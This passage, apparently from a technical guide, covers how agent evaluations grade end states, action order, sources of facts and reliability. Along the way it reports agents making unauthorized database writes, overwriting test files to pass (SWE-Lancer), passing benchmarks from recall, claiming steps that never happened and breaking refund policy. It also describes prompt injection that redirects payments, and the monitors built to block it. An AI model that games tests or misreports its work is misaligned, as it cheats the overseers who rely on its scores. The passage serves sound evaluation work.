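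Newer tasks in the family are harder. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* added a bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents. The grader checks whether the agent made the right updates to the bank's database, such as freezing a card or issuing a credit. At release, the best model, GPT-5.2, passed about 25% of the tasks, and only 40% when given exactly the documents it needed. In *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent builds a customer-service agent, which then serves simulated customers. Agents built by Claude Opus 5 passed 23.9% of these conversations, while an expert-built reference passed 82.2%. Without the reference score, a reader might assume that 100% was attainable.

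### Side effects and required events

An evaluator can catch unwanted changes by comparing the whole database with the expected one, as τ-bench does, or by writing separate tests, as the 2024 benchmark AppWorld does. AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps, including Gmail, Venmo and Spotify, which the agent operates by writing programs. *ProST* (2025), which used AppWorld to test teams of small models, describes 750 tasks that need 9.8 calls to the apps on average. After the agent finishes, the grader runs handwritten tests on the final database. According to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), these tests cover unintended changes as well as completion of the task. For a task to repay a friend, one test could require a payment of the right amount and another could require that no other payment had been made.

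Comparing whole databases catches any unexpected difference, including harmless ones such as a changed timestamp. Separate tests can ignore harmless differences, but they only catch changes that their author thought of. A broad test, such as one checking that no table except payments has changed, avoids much of this weakness. Both methods work as well for several agents as for one, because neither depends on which agent made a change.

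Side effects are common enough to matter. *Task Success Is Not Enough* reports that 89.2% of 2,211 runs by 11 models met the goal, and that 12.8% of these successful runs also contained an unauthorized write. The 12.8% figure overstates how often agents complete a task and also make an unauthorized write, because it includes ambiguous requests for which the benchmark sets no goal, so every run meets it automatically. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs contained an unauthorized write.

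Completion rates are a poor guide to how often a model makes unauthorized writes. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met the goal in 87.6% and 88.1% of runs, but DeepSeek made unauthorized writes in 23.9% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

Some requirements concern what happens during the run. ToolSandbox, another 2024 benchmark, defines milestones, which Wan and colleagues describe as intermediate and final points that the grader looks for during a conversation with tools. For example, if an agent has to turn on a phone's connection before sending a message, each step could have its own milestone. An evaluator can also define forbidden events, any one of which fails the run. For the refund, "the reviewer has approved" would be a milestone, and "money leaves the account before approval" would be a forbidden event. Checking for either requires a record of the run as well as its final state.

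### End-state checks for the refund

Suppose the refund run ended with a truthful message telling the customer that 480 euros were on the way. Five checks on the end state would give these results:

| Check | Expected | Found after the run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of refunds on order 1182 | 1 | 1 | Pass |
| Amount refunded | 40 euros | 480 euros | Fail |
| Recipient | The customer | The customer | Pass |
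| Other orders and customer records | No change | No change | Pass |
| Amount stated in the message | The amount refunded | 480 euros | Pass |

Only the second check fails, and it is the only one that needs the figure of 40 euros. The message check passes because it compares two outputs of the same run that contain the same error. The reviewer's comparison of the refund with the order total had the same weakness. An evaluator therefore has to take the expected amount from the customer's original message. If the evaluator took it from the intake agent's summary, it would be 480 euros and all five checks would pass.

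The run fails, even though four of its five checks pass. An average score of 80% would hide that the failed check is the reason the shop lost 440 euros.

### How graders go wrong

The grader is also software, and its errors can be larger than the differences between the agents it compares. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) turned known problems into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Under the checklist, a task is valid if the agents that can solve it are exactly those with the ability being tested, and an outcome check is valid if passing it means the agent completed the task. Seven of the ten benchmarks violated the first condition, and seven violated the second.

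For comparisons of states, the checklist requires that the answer key include every state a successful agent could produce, that the grader also check things that should not change, and that the expected state be too complex for a trivial action to produce. τ-bench did not meet the last requirement. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct final database is the original one. An agent that returned empty responses passed all of these tasks and scored 38%, compared with 35% for an agent running GPT-4o.

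Zhu and colleagues measured similar effects elsewhere:

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (paid programming jobs) | Agents can overwrite the test files | 100% possible without solving any task |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on web applications) | The grader looks for a delay command in the database log, even if the command never ran | 32.5% too high |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | About 31% too high |
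| WebArena (use of websites) | The grader ignores irrelevant additions, and an LLM judge accepts some empty replies | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld (computer use), browser tasks | Real websites changed after the benchmark came out | 28% too low |

The OSWorld result is a reason to take the first grading step seriously. The researchers found that 13 of OSWorld's 46 browser tasks no longer worked because the grader searched for page elements that the websites' owners had since moved or renamed. A stored copy of each site would have prevented this.

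Answer keys can also be wrong. In one τ-bench task, the policy allowed compensation for a delayed flight only after the customer had changed or cancelled the booking. The customer wanted neither, but the key still required a $150 certificate, so an agent that followed the policy failed. Elsewhere, the key accepted only a booking with no checked bags, although one with three free bags was equally valid. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that such faults limited scores to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail ones. They also found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions lacked necessary details, such as which of two credit cards to use.

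Correcting the tasks changed the ranking of models. On the original airline tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.3%, Qwen3-Thinking 49.3% and GPT-5 45.3%. On the corrected version, GPT-5 came first with 78.9%, followed by Claude with 72.1% and Qwen with 58.5%.

Princeton HAL now warns on its leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)* that 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults, and it offers a separate leaderboard for the other 26. Sierra has since merged many corrections into the benchmark, which helps explain why recent models can score above the old limit of 70%. Yano and colleagues still judged about 10% of the airline and retail tasks invalid, so a difference of a few points between two models near 87% is weak evidence that one is better.

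### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

In programming benchmarks, the end state is a changed set of files and the grader is a set of tests. SWE-bench gives an agent a reported problem in a real Python project. Some tests fail on the original code and must pass after the repair, while others already passed and must still pass, which guards against side effects. The agent doesn't see the tests. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 problems, each checked by three experts.

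That checking was not enough. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and demanded a particular implementation. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the problem description, so a working repair that used a different name failed.
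- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, while the tests also covered two other bugs that the original programmer had fixed at the same time.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems the engineers examined, all of which a strong model had trouble with, and faulty tests are one cause of such trouble. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the full set of 500. Even 16% is well above the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI gives as its earlier estimate on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

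Agents could also pass the tests through recall rather than skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

### Three trials for a grader

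Evaluators can find many of these faults before testing any agent. Wan and colleagues put the grader of every subtask in their benchmark through three trials, without using a language model:

1. An empty run, in which the agent does nothing, must fail.
2. A reference solution must pass.
3. A run with corrupted evidence must fail. The evaluator takes the reference solution's results and damages the evidence for each check.

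The first trial would have exposed τ-bench's 38%. The usual fix for tasks where the database should stay the same is to require something else, such as telling the customer why the agent cannot change the ticket. *Task Success Is Not Enough* has a similar gap. By its rules, an agent that did nothing would pass all 45 ambiguous tasks, 22% of the total, because the grader checks that the agent made no writes but not that it asked a question.

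An empty run can also reveal a check that the harness satisfies on its own. *SheetMind* (2025), which tests spreadsheet agents alone and in teams, scored the untouched workbooks as a baseline. It also dropped the common check that the output file exists and opens. Every run would have passed it, because the harness copied the input file to the output location before the agents began.

An empty run leaves no refund on the order, so the refund grader's first check fails, as it should. The check for changes to other records passes, which is fine because the run as a whole still fails. The reference solution is a refund of 40 euros with a matching message.

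Each of the five checks needs a corrupted run that it alone can catch. If the evaluator changes the refund in the database to 41 euros but leaves the message at 40, the message check fails, so the grader rejects the run even if the amount check is missing. If the evaluator changes both figures to 41, only the amount check can catch the error.

These trials mainly detect graders that are too lenient. The flawed tests in the SWE-bench audit would have passed the first two trials, because they rejected an unchanged program and accepted the original programmer's repair. To find a grader that is too strict, an evaluator needs several correct solutions by people who have not seen the tests. A wrong answer key is even harder to detect, since a reference solution made from the key contains the same mistake. The 150-dollar certificate would pass as the reference solution, and only someone comparing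 it with the policy would notice the error.

Wan and colleagues also required a weaker model than the one that wrote the subtasks to solve each of them in at least three of ten attempts, which gave some evidence that an agent could do the work. One reviewer then looked for wrong answers that the finished grader accepted and right answers that it rejected. The reviewer found six such answers, all due to mistakes in the grader's code, although every subtask had passed the three trials. The reviewer made only one pass, so there may be more.

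### Right results reached the wrong way

Grading the end state, even without error, doesn't show how the agents reached it. Elkoussy and Perez illustrate this with two runs of an agent that answers questions about a program's code. In one run, the agent searches the files and reads the relevant one, while in the other it gives the same answer from memory without opening a file. Both runs pass, but the second approach will fail without warning once the code differs from that memory.

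Luck can also hide a fault in the handoff between agents. Suppose the intake agent never passes on the amount a customer wants back, but 90% of refund requests are for the whole order. If the payment agent always refunds the order total, end-state grading gives the team a 90% success rate, even though every handoff lacks essential information. If the test cases contained only whole-order refunds, the rate would be 100%.

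A final state also doesn't show actions that the agents reversed. If the agent that renamed a user account to "Alex Turner" had restored the old name before the run ended, comparing the accounts would have shown nothing wrong.

Grading the end state also misses the order of events. If the payment agent sends 40 euros and the reviewer approves the refund a minute later, the database holds the same refund and approval as if the reviewer had gone first. The timestamps would show which came first, but graders usually ignore them because they change with every run.

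## Checking the order of actions and the source of facts

The triage agent mentioned earlier skips the check for contraindications (conditions that make a treatment dangerous). It may still recommend a suitable drug if the patient has none, but the same omission could kill a patient who has one. Grading the recommendations exposes the problem only if the test cases include a patient with a contraindication, whereas checking for the missing step exposes it in every run.

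The refund team can also reach the right result by luck. Suppose the intake agent now passes on the customer's whole message, including the figure of 40 euros. The reviewer approves a refund of 40 euros, the payment agent pays it, and the intake agent tells the customer. No agent calls `get_order` to look up what the item cost. The item cost 40 euros, so the run passes all five end-state checks. But the team relied on the customer for the price, and would have refunded 60 euros if the customer had asked for 60.

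### Writing rules about a trace

Engineers often write procedural rules in linear temporal logic, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for reasoning about programs. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes temporal logic as the dominant language for specifying what an agent must do. The original logic covers runs that never end. Agent runs do end, so researchers mostly use a version for finite traces, with these operators:

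- Always (G): the statement holds at this step and every later one.
- Eventually (F): it holds at this step or at a later one before the run ends.
- Next (X): it holds at the very next step. At the last step of a run this is false, because there is no next step.
- Weak until (W): one statement holds until another becomes true, or to the end of the run if the other never does. This is a way to write "before".

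Three rules for the refund team look like this, where ¬ means "not" and → means "if, then":

| Rule | In plain words | In temporal logic |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | No refund until an agent has looked up the order | ¬refund W lookup |
| Approval | No refund until the reviewer has approved | ¬refund W approval |
| Message | After every refund, eventually a message to the customer | G(refund → F message) |

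A run without a refund satisfies all three rules, as it should. AgentLTL, Elkoussy and Perez's rule language, also has a built-in "before" test that fails if either call is missing. Using it for the lookup rule would penalize a team that correctly declined a refund.

Rules can refer only to events in the trace. If the reviewer approves a refund in a chat message, the harness has to turn that message into an event. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the agent an extra tool, `action_confirmed`, that does nothing except record a customer's consent to a change.

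### From rules to a score

AgentLTL represents each tool call as an event with a tool name, arguments, a result and a position in the trace. For a team of agents, an evaluator should add the name of the agent that made the call. Otherwise the payment agent could satisfy the approval rule by approving its own refund.

Tool names alone are not enough either. A lookup of order 1181 would satisfy the lookup rule before a refund on order 1182. AgentLTL solves this with quantifiers, which apply a rule to every value in a list that the software extracts from the trace:

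1. The software collects every order number that appears in a refund call. Here the list contains only 1182.
2. It inserts each number into the rule, giving "no refund on order 1182 until a lookup of order 1182".
3. It checks each resulting rule, and all of them must hold.

Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score is

C = 1 − (weight of the broken rules) / (weight of all the rules)

Suppose the lookup rule has weight 2 and the other two have weight 1 each. The team that paid 40 euros without a lookup broke only the lookup rule, so it scores 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

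The team that paid 480 euros did look up the order. It broke the approval rule because the reviewer approved the refund after the payment, and it then told the customer what it had paid. Its score is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, which is higher than the score of the team that paid the right amount, even though it lost the shop 440 euros. A compliance score covers only the procedure, so an evaluator also has to report the end state.

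The choice of weights can also hide serious errors. Elkoussy and Perez sort their rules into six weighted layers: 4 for the overall sequence of calls, 3 for the order of individual pairs, 3 for the number of calls, 2 for the choice of branch, 1.5 for arguments that the task states, and 1 for exact arguments, including computed ones. They kept the last weight low so that one early arithmetic error would not ruin the score.

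With one rule in each layer, a misplaced call that breaks both ordering rules scores 0.52. A refund of 480 euros when the task stated 40 breaks only the two argument rules and scores 0.83. Those weights would be a poor choice for a payment system. If a rule must never be broken, the evaluator should report each violation separately instead of averaging it into the score.

### Right answers from the wrong sequence

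Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models from the Gemma, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi families, each working alone. The tasks came from twelve templates for procedures with loops, branches and lists. The tools had names such as `tool_a` and did fixed arithmetic, so knowledge of the world didn't help. The reference traces had 2 to 50 calls, and each model made 360 runs.

Of the six layers, every model was weakest on the overall sequence. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94.4% of runs but passed only 15.3% of the sequence checks. Qwen3-Next-80B had a high average compliance score of 0.874, but only 43.3% of its answers were right.

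However, an agent can do a task correctly and still get a low sequence score, because the rules for each task came from a single reference trace. In one template, the agent gets a list of numbers, sends each even number to one tool and each odd number to another, and then adds up the results. If the list runs even, odd, even, the tool calls in the reference trace follow that order. An agent that handles both even numbers first breaks the sequence rule, even though it gets the same sum because the tools keep no memory of earlier calls.

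Elkoussy and Perez interpret many of the ordering failures as shortcuts, such as making several calls at once when the procedure listed them one after another. Their scores do not separate harmless shortcuts from harmful ones.

An evaluator can avoid most of this by requiring an order only where there is a reason for it. A team of agents that needs five independent lookups before a payment can make them in 120 different orders. Requiring the sequence from one trace would reject 119 of these, while requiring only that every lookup come before the payment would accept them all.

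### Where a value came from

Rules can also cover the source of a fact. AgentLTL's grounding rule requires every entity in the final answer, such as a name, a file path or a number, to appear in some tool result. In the lucky refund, no lookup returned the figure of 40 euros, so the rule should flag it unless another tool's result contains it. A payment tool may well respond with "refunded 40 euros", which would satisfy the rule, so the evaluator has to specify which tools count as sources.

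Elkoussy and Perez tried the rule on questions about where a function or class was defined in one of 16 Python projects. Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-397B and Gemma-4-31B, each working alone, could list directories and read files. Only the contents of files the agent had opened counted as evidence. The two larger models answered correctly about half the time, but none of their correct answers under the default instructions passed the grounding rule.

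Some of those answers probably came from memory, but the rule is also very strict. An answer fails if it contains even one unsupported name, or a correct path that the agent saw in a directory listing without opening the file.

A contradiction in Elkoussy and Perez's paper weakens the evidence that the models were recalling famous code. They write that correctness fell from 52% to 24% as projects became less popular, which would fit recall, but their appendix lists 52% for the least popular projects and 24% for the most popular.

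Refusals pass the rule automatically because they name nothing to check. When the researchers told the models to answer only from files they had opened or else say they didn't know, 91.7% of Qwen3.5-397B's grounded answers were refusals. An evaluator should count refusals separately.

A grounded value can still be wrong. Under the default instructions, 48.4% of Qwen3.5-9B's answers were grounded but incorrect. Typically, the agent had opened a file and then named it as the function's location, although the function was defined elsewhere. Similarly, the 480 euros in the payment came from `get_order`, but that was the price of the whole order.

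To catch that, a rule has to tie the amount to the customer's request. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes a monitor, ContrAgent, that can store a value early in a run and compare it with an argument in a later tool call. If the harness stored the 40 euros from the customer's request, a rule that no refund may exceed the stored amount would block the payment of 480 euros.

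Some tool-call arguments should not come from tool results. An attacker can hide instructions, such as to send money to the attacker's account, in an email or web page that an agent reads. Xiao and colleagues therefore treated a value as untrusted if a tool result had introduced it and the user had not named it. ContrAgent blocked an action with outside effects if its target was untrusted and did not belong to the task.

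They replayed recorded attacks on 22 models, and the share that succeeded fell from 18.0% to 5.3%. The benchmark's reference solutions helped define which targets belonged to a task, an advantage a live system would lack. For the refund, the rules should require the item's price to come from the order record and the recipient from the customer's account.

### Before an action or after the run

An evaluator can check all these rules on a finished trace. A monitor can check some of them during a run by adding each proposed call to the trace so far and testing whether the rules can still hold. If every possible continuation would break a rule, the monitor can stop the call.

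| Rule for the refund team | When a violation becomes certain |
|---|---|
| An agent looks up the order before the refund | An agent proposes a refund and the trace contains no lookup |
| The team makes at most one refund | An agent proposes another refund |
| The action right after a refund is a log entry | An agent proposes anything else |
| A message follows within three actions | The third action after the refund is not a message and neither were the first two |
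| A message follows eventually | The run ends without one |

The last rule is hard to enforce during a run because the agent can always send the message later. When the agent tries to end the session, ContrAgent reminds it of unfinished duties. Rules about a tool's result can't prevent the call either, because they can only be checked after the tool has run. Xiao and colleagues note that a monitor can hide the result from the agent, but that this does not undo what the tool did.

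Elkoussy and Perez compared warnings with forced termination. When a call broke a rule, the warning monitor blocked it and explained why, but let the call through if the agent immediately repeated it unchanged. Forced termination ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule.

| Model | Compliance: no intervention | Compliance: warnings | Compliance: termination | Correct: no intervention | Correct: warnings | Correct: termination |
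|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 27.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 50.8% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 43.3% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 55.6% | 78.6% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 98.9% | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 94.4% | 71.1% | 64.4% |
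| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 82.8% | 76.7% | 59.7% |

Warnings raised compliance for five of the seven models but lowered accuracy for five. Average accuracy still rose by about two percentage points, entirely because of large gains for Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had usually found the right answer by its own route, lost 23 points, possibly because the monitor was blocking routes that worked.

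Forced termination ends an agent's run, so the agent can't go on to correct a mistake. Elkoussy and Perez write that this was the worst setting for four models. By their compliance scores, it was the worst for only three (Qwen3-Next, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6), though it gave the fewest correct answers for five.

### Agent-C and ContrAgent

Agent-C, the system that Kamath and colleagues built, intervenes while the model is still writing a call. Its rules can refer to the database as well as the trace. In one test, a customer wants a refund sent to a PayPal account, although the shop's policy allows only the original payment method or a gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the policy in its instructions and tried to make the refund to PayPal anyway. Agent-C handles such a case as follows:

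1. The model writes a refund call.
2. Agent-C looks up whether the payment method in the call matches the one on the order.
3. It translates the rules, the trace and the proposed call into logical formulas and gives them to a solver, a program that determines whether any continuation could satisfy them all.
4. If none could, Agent-C discards the call and has the model write another. With an open model, it can go back to an earlier point in the model's output. With a closed model, it has to send a new request.

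Kamath and colleagues tested single agents on τ-bench's customer-service tasks. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed the rules in 93.0% of retail runs and 70.0% of airline runs, and GPT-5 did so in 91.9% and 71.3%. With Agent-C, both models obeyed the rules in every run, as expected, because Agent-C lets through only calls that satisfy them.

The agents also completed more tasks. Sonnet's completion rate rose from 76.5% to 80.5% on retail tasks and from 42.0% to 43.5% on airline tasks. Part of the gain may come from the scoring, which counted a completed task as a failure if the agent had broken a rule along the way. With Qwen3-32B, the checks increased the average time for an ordinary task from 333 seconds to 480.

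ContrAgent divides each rule into an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee about the agent itself. This suits teams of agents well because each agent's surroundings include the other agents. The payment agent's contract could assume that each request contains an item and an amount, and guarantee that the agent pays no more than that amount. In the refund run, "refund order 1182" would break the assumption because it gives no amount. ContrAgent could detect this with a simple text pattern and stop the run before any money moved, without attributing the fault to the payment agent.

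So far this is only a possibility. Xiao and colleagues list contracts between several agents as future work, and they tested single agents. On SOPBench, which covers seven customer-service fields, they used Gemini 2.5 Flash with four kinds of supervision:

| Supervision | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% |
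| A second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

Written instructions made the agent too cautious, especially when there were many of them. On tasks with ten or more constraints, it completed only 18% of the permitted ones, compared with 100% under ContrAgent. As a monitor, ContrAgent can prevent bad actions, but the agent still has to find good ones. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, ContrAgent still blocked 98% of forbidden tasks, but the completion rate fell to 68%.

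The two systems also differ in how they combine rules. Suppose one rule requires a message after every refund and another forbids messages once the case is closed. If an agent makes a refund and then proposes closing the case before sending the message, the closure would break neither rule immediately but would make it impossible to satisfy both. Agent-C's solver checks all the rules together and would reject the closure. ContrAgent checks each contract separately during a run, so it would allow the closure.

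### Faulty steps in teams of agents

*Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) audits a real multi-agent system, though in a simulated setting. In AssetOpsBench, an orchestrator divides questions about industrial equipment among four specialist agents, which handle sensor data, failure modes, forecasting and work orders. Another agent writes the final answer. Human reviewers examined 225 traces, covering 42 questions and six model configurations that the paper does not name.

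They found at least one hallucination in 68.3% of the runs. The paper defines the term broadly, as any thought or action that the evidence, the task or the agent's role does not support. The most common kind was procedural (95 of 247 cases), where an agent skipped, reordered or invented a required step, or claimed to have finished a step that never happened. In another 49 cases, an agent went beyond its role.

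One question was whether the water flow in a chiller had shown any anomalies in a certain week. The sensor agent downloaded the data and confirmed that the right sensor was there. The forecasting agent then ran the anomaly detector, which returned nothing, but the summarizing agent reported anomalies.

Every call was in the right order, so a sequence rule would have passed this run. A grounding rule that checks names and numbers could also miss the error, because the false part of the answer was essentially the word "yes". A rule requiring the detector to return a result before any agent reports a finding would have caught it. Correct order was a weak safeguard across the audit, since 43.7% of the runs with a correct sequence of agents still contained a hallucination.

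The audit is less convincing as evidence that faulty steps often lie behind acceptable answers, because in this system they mostly occurred in runs that visibly failed. Only 2.3% of the runs that the benchmark marked as completing the task contained a hallucination, compared with 90.0% of the others.

Xiao and colleagues applied 37 policy rules to 4,464 recorded runs from τ²-bench and found many more violations in successful runs. The recorded runs came from single agents using four older models. For example, in 46% of the phone-support runs where o4-mini reached the right final state, it took an action before looking up the customer's data usage. The two studies count different things, since an agent can break a company's policy without making anything up.

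### Who writes the rules

The choice of rules can greatly change a result. In the same τ²-bench runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the right final state in all four attempts on 59.6% of the retail tasks. When Xiao and colleagues also required every attempt to follow the policy, the figure fell to zero. Nearly all the violations were of one rule, which forbids the agent from writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the figure was 59%. Evaluators should therefore report violations rule by rule, so that readers can see when a single rule accounts for most of the failures.

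Missing rules are harder to notice. Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 unsafe SOPBench runs from 23 models, and their rules caught about 75% of them. They attribute nearly all the misses to gaps in the rules, because correcting the most important input to the checks raised the share caught by only 0.3 percentage points.

Language models can help write the rules. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn the retail policy into Agent-C rules, and an agent using Qwen3-8B then completed 42.1% of the tasks, the same as with handwritten rules. This test covered only one policy and one agent, and the generated rules contained some unnecessary checks. Xiao and colleagues also used a model to draft rules, but people reviewed them before use. That review is important because a monitor will consistently enforce a rule even if it is mistaken.

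### When agents work at the same time

The rules so far assume a single ordered trace. If two agents work in parallel, their calls may have no meaningful order, and clocks on different machines can disagree. An evaluator can still determine some of the order from messages, because one agent must send a message before another can receive it. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) addresses rules for this setting.

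Designers can also fix the pattern of messages in advance. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) presents a language for specifying which agent sends what to whom. The language can guarantee before a run that the agents will not wait for one another forever, but not that a model's output or a tool's result is correct. For the refund team, such a design could ensure that the intake agent's message reached the lookup agent, but the message could still leave out the 40 euros.

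## Repeating runs and lengthening tasks to measure reliability

The checks described so far cover a single run, and another run of the same task may go differently. Language models usually generate text partly at random. Even with that randomness turned off, small differences in arithmetic on busy servers can change the output. To measure how reliable a team of agents is, an evaluator has to run each task several times and then try longer tasks.

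### At least one success, or all successes

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. τ-bench introduced pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. Pass@k suits work such as programming, where tests can identify an attempt that works. A shop that issues refunds needs pass^k, because every attempt moves money.

Suppose an evaluator has run a task n times and c of the runs succeeded. The estimate of pass^k for that task is

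C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With 6 successes in 8 runs and k = 4, there are 70 ways to choose four runs, and 15 of them contain only successes. The estimate is 15/70, or 0.21. The evaluator does this for every task and averages the results. For pass@k, the formula is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). In this example it gives 1, because with only two failures any four runs include a success.

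Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power is simpler and gives 0.75^4 = 0.32. This estimate is too high on average, because a lucky batch of runs raises it by more than an equally unlucky batch lowers it.

Two systems with the same average can differ greatly on these measures:

| System | Average success | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on every task with probability 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.9997 | 0.33 |
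| Always solves 80% of the tasks and never the rest | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In the refund team, the first pattern could arise if the lookup agent misread one order in five at random. The second could arise if the intake agent never passed on the refund amount and a fifth of the customers wanted only a partial refund. An engineer can reproduce the second fault at will, but repeating a per-call test of the payment agent wouldn't reveal it, because that agent would make the expected call every time.

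Real agents fall in between. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites τ-bench's original retail results, in which a single agent running GPT-4o succeeded 61% of the time and had a pass^8 of 25%. With a 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been 2%. The agent must have succeeded almost every time on some tasks and much less often on others.

### How much a repeated run adds

Suppose an evaluator runs 50 tasks five times each, and 200 of the 250 runs succeed. If the runs count as 250 independent observations, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points and the 95% interval goes from about 75% to 85%. This interval is correct for the first system in the table. For the second system, the other four runs of each task only repeat the first run's result, so there are only 50 independent observations. The standard error is then 5.7 points and the interval goes from 69% to 91%.

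A harness that resets everything between runs doesn't solve this. The five runs still share the task's difficulty, its wording and any mistake in its answer key. Resampling whole tasks, a method called the cluster bootstrap, gives a suitable interval in both cases:

1. For each task, calculate the figure of interest, such as the success rate or the estimate of pass^k.
2. Draw 50 tasks at random from the 50, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Each task brings all its runs with it.
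3. Average the figure over the tasks drawn.
4. Repeat the draw 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages is the interval.

To compare two systems, the evaluator should use the same draw for both and record the difference, because a task that is hard for one system is often hard for the other. If tasks come in families, like the subtasks that share a simulated world in APIFlow-Bench, the evaluator should draw whole families. The resulting interval describes performance on other tasks of the same kind. Someone who cares only about these 50 tasks can keep them fixed and resample the runs within each.

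The method fails when every run succeeds, since every draw then gives 100%. An evaluator can instead calculate how likely a run of successes would be at a given failure rate. If the true failure rate were 1%, the probability of 299 successes in a row would be just under 5%. Claiming 99% reliability with 95% confidence therefore takes about 300 independent runs without a failure. Six repetitions of 50 tasks would support that claim only for those 50 tasks.

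### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that a success rate leaves out most of what engineers in aviation or nuclear power mean by reliability. They propose twelve measures in four groups:

| Dimension | What it covers | Main calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether results, actions and costs stay the same across runs | Averages of several scores, described below |
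| Robustness | Tool faults, changed data formats, rephrased requests | Accuracy under the change divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence fits its results | 1 minus the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome (0 or 1) |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how badly | 1 minus the violation rate times the average severity |

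The overall score is the average of the first three. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because averaging would hide rare disasters. An agent that did the worst possible damage in one run in a hundred would still score 0.99.

Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on a task. The system that succeeds on every task with probability 0.8 gets 0.36, and the one that always solves the same 80% gets 1. An agent that always fails also gets 1, so the score is hard to interpret without the success rate. Estimating p from only a few runs also inflates the score. With five runs per task, the first system would score 0.49 on average instead of 0.36, and an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0.

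Two further scores compare the paths of different runs. One depends on how often each kind of action occurs, and the other on the order of the actions. Suppose one refund run goes lookup, approval, refund, message, and another goes lookup, refund, approval, message. The frequencies are identical, so the first score is 1. Turning one four-action sequence into the other takes two edits, so the second score is 0.5. Swapping the lookup and the approval in the first run would also give 0.5, even though the refund would still come after the reviewer's approval, so an evaluator still needs procedural rules to tell which changes of order matter.

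The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each as a single agent. Each agent tried every task five times. The tasks were 165 from GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and work with files, and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench without known faults. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rewording a request still caused trouble for many models, while tool faults and format changes usually did not. Newer agents' stated confidence matched their success rates much better, but on GAIA it was no better at separating the tasks they would solve from the ones they wouldn't.

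Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order, a pattern that Rabanser and colleagues call "what but not when". Part of the gap between the frequency and order scores comes from their formulas. Two runs with the same order always have the same frequencies, but two runs with the same frequencies can differ in order. The order score can also never exceed the frequency score, so the size of the gap is informative but its direction is not.

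The paper also reports that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, which it attributes to large models having more ways to solve a task. This finding is tentative because one of the two benchmarks had only 26 tasks. The researchers turned off random word choice where they could, but reasoning models don't allow this and ran with their makers' defaults, so the settings also differed between models.

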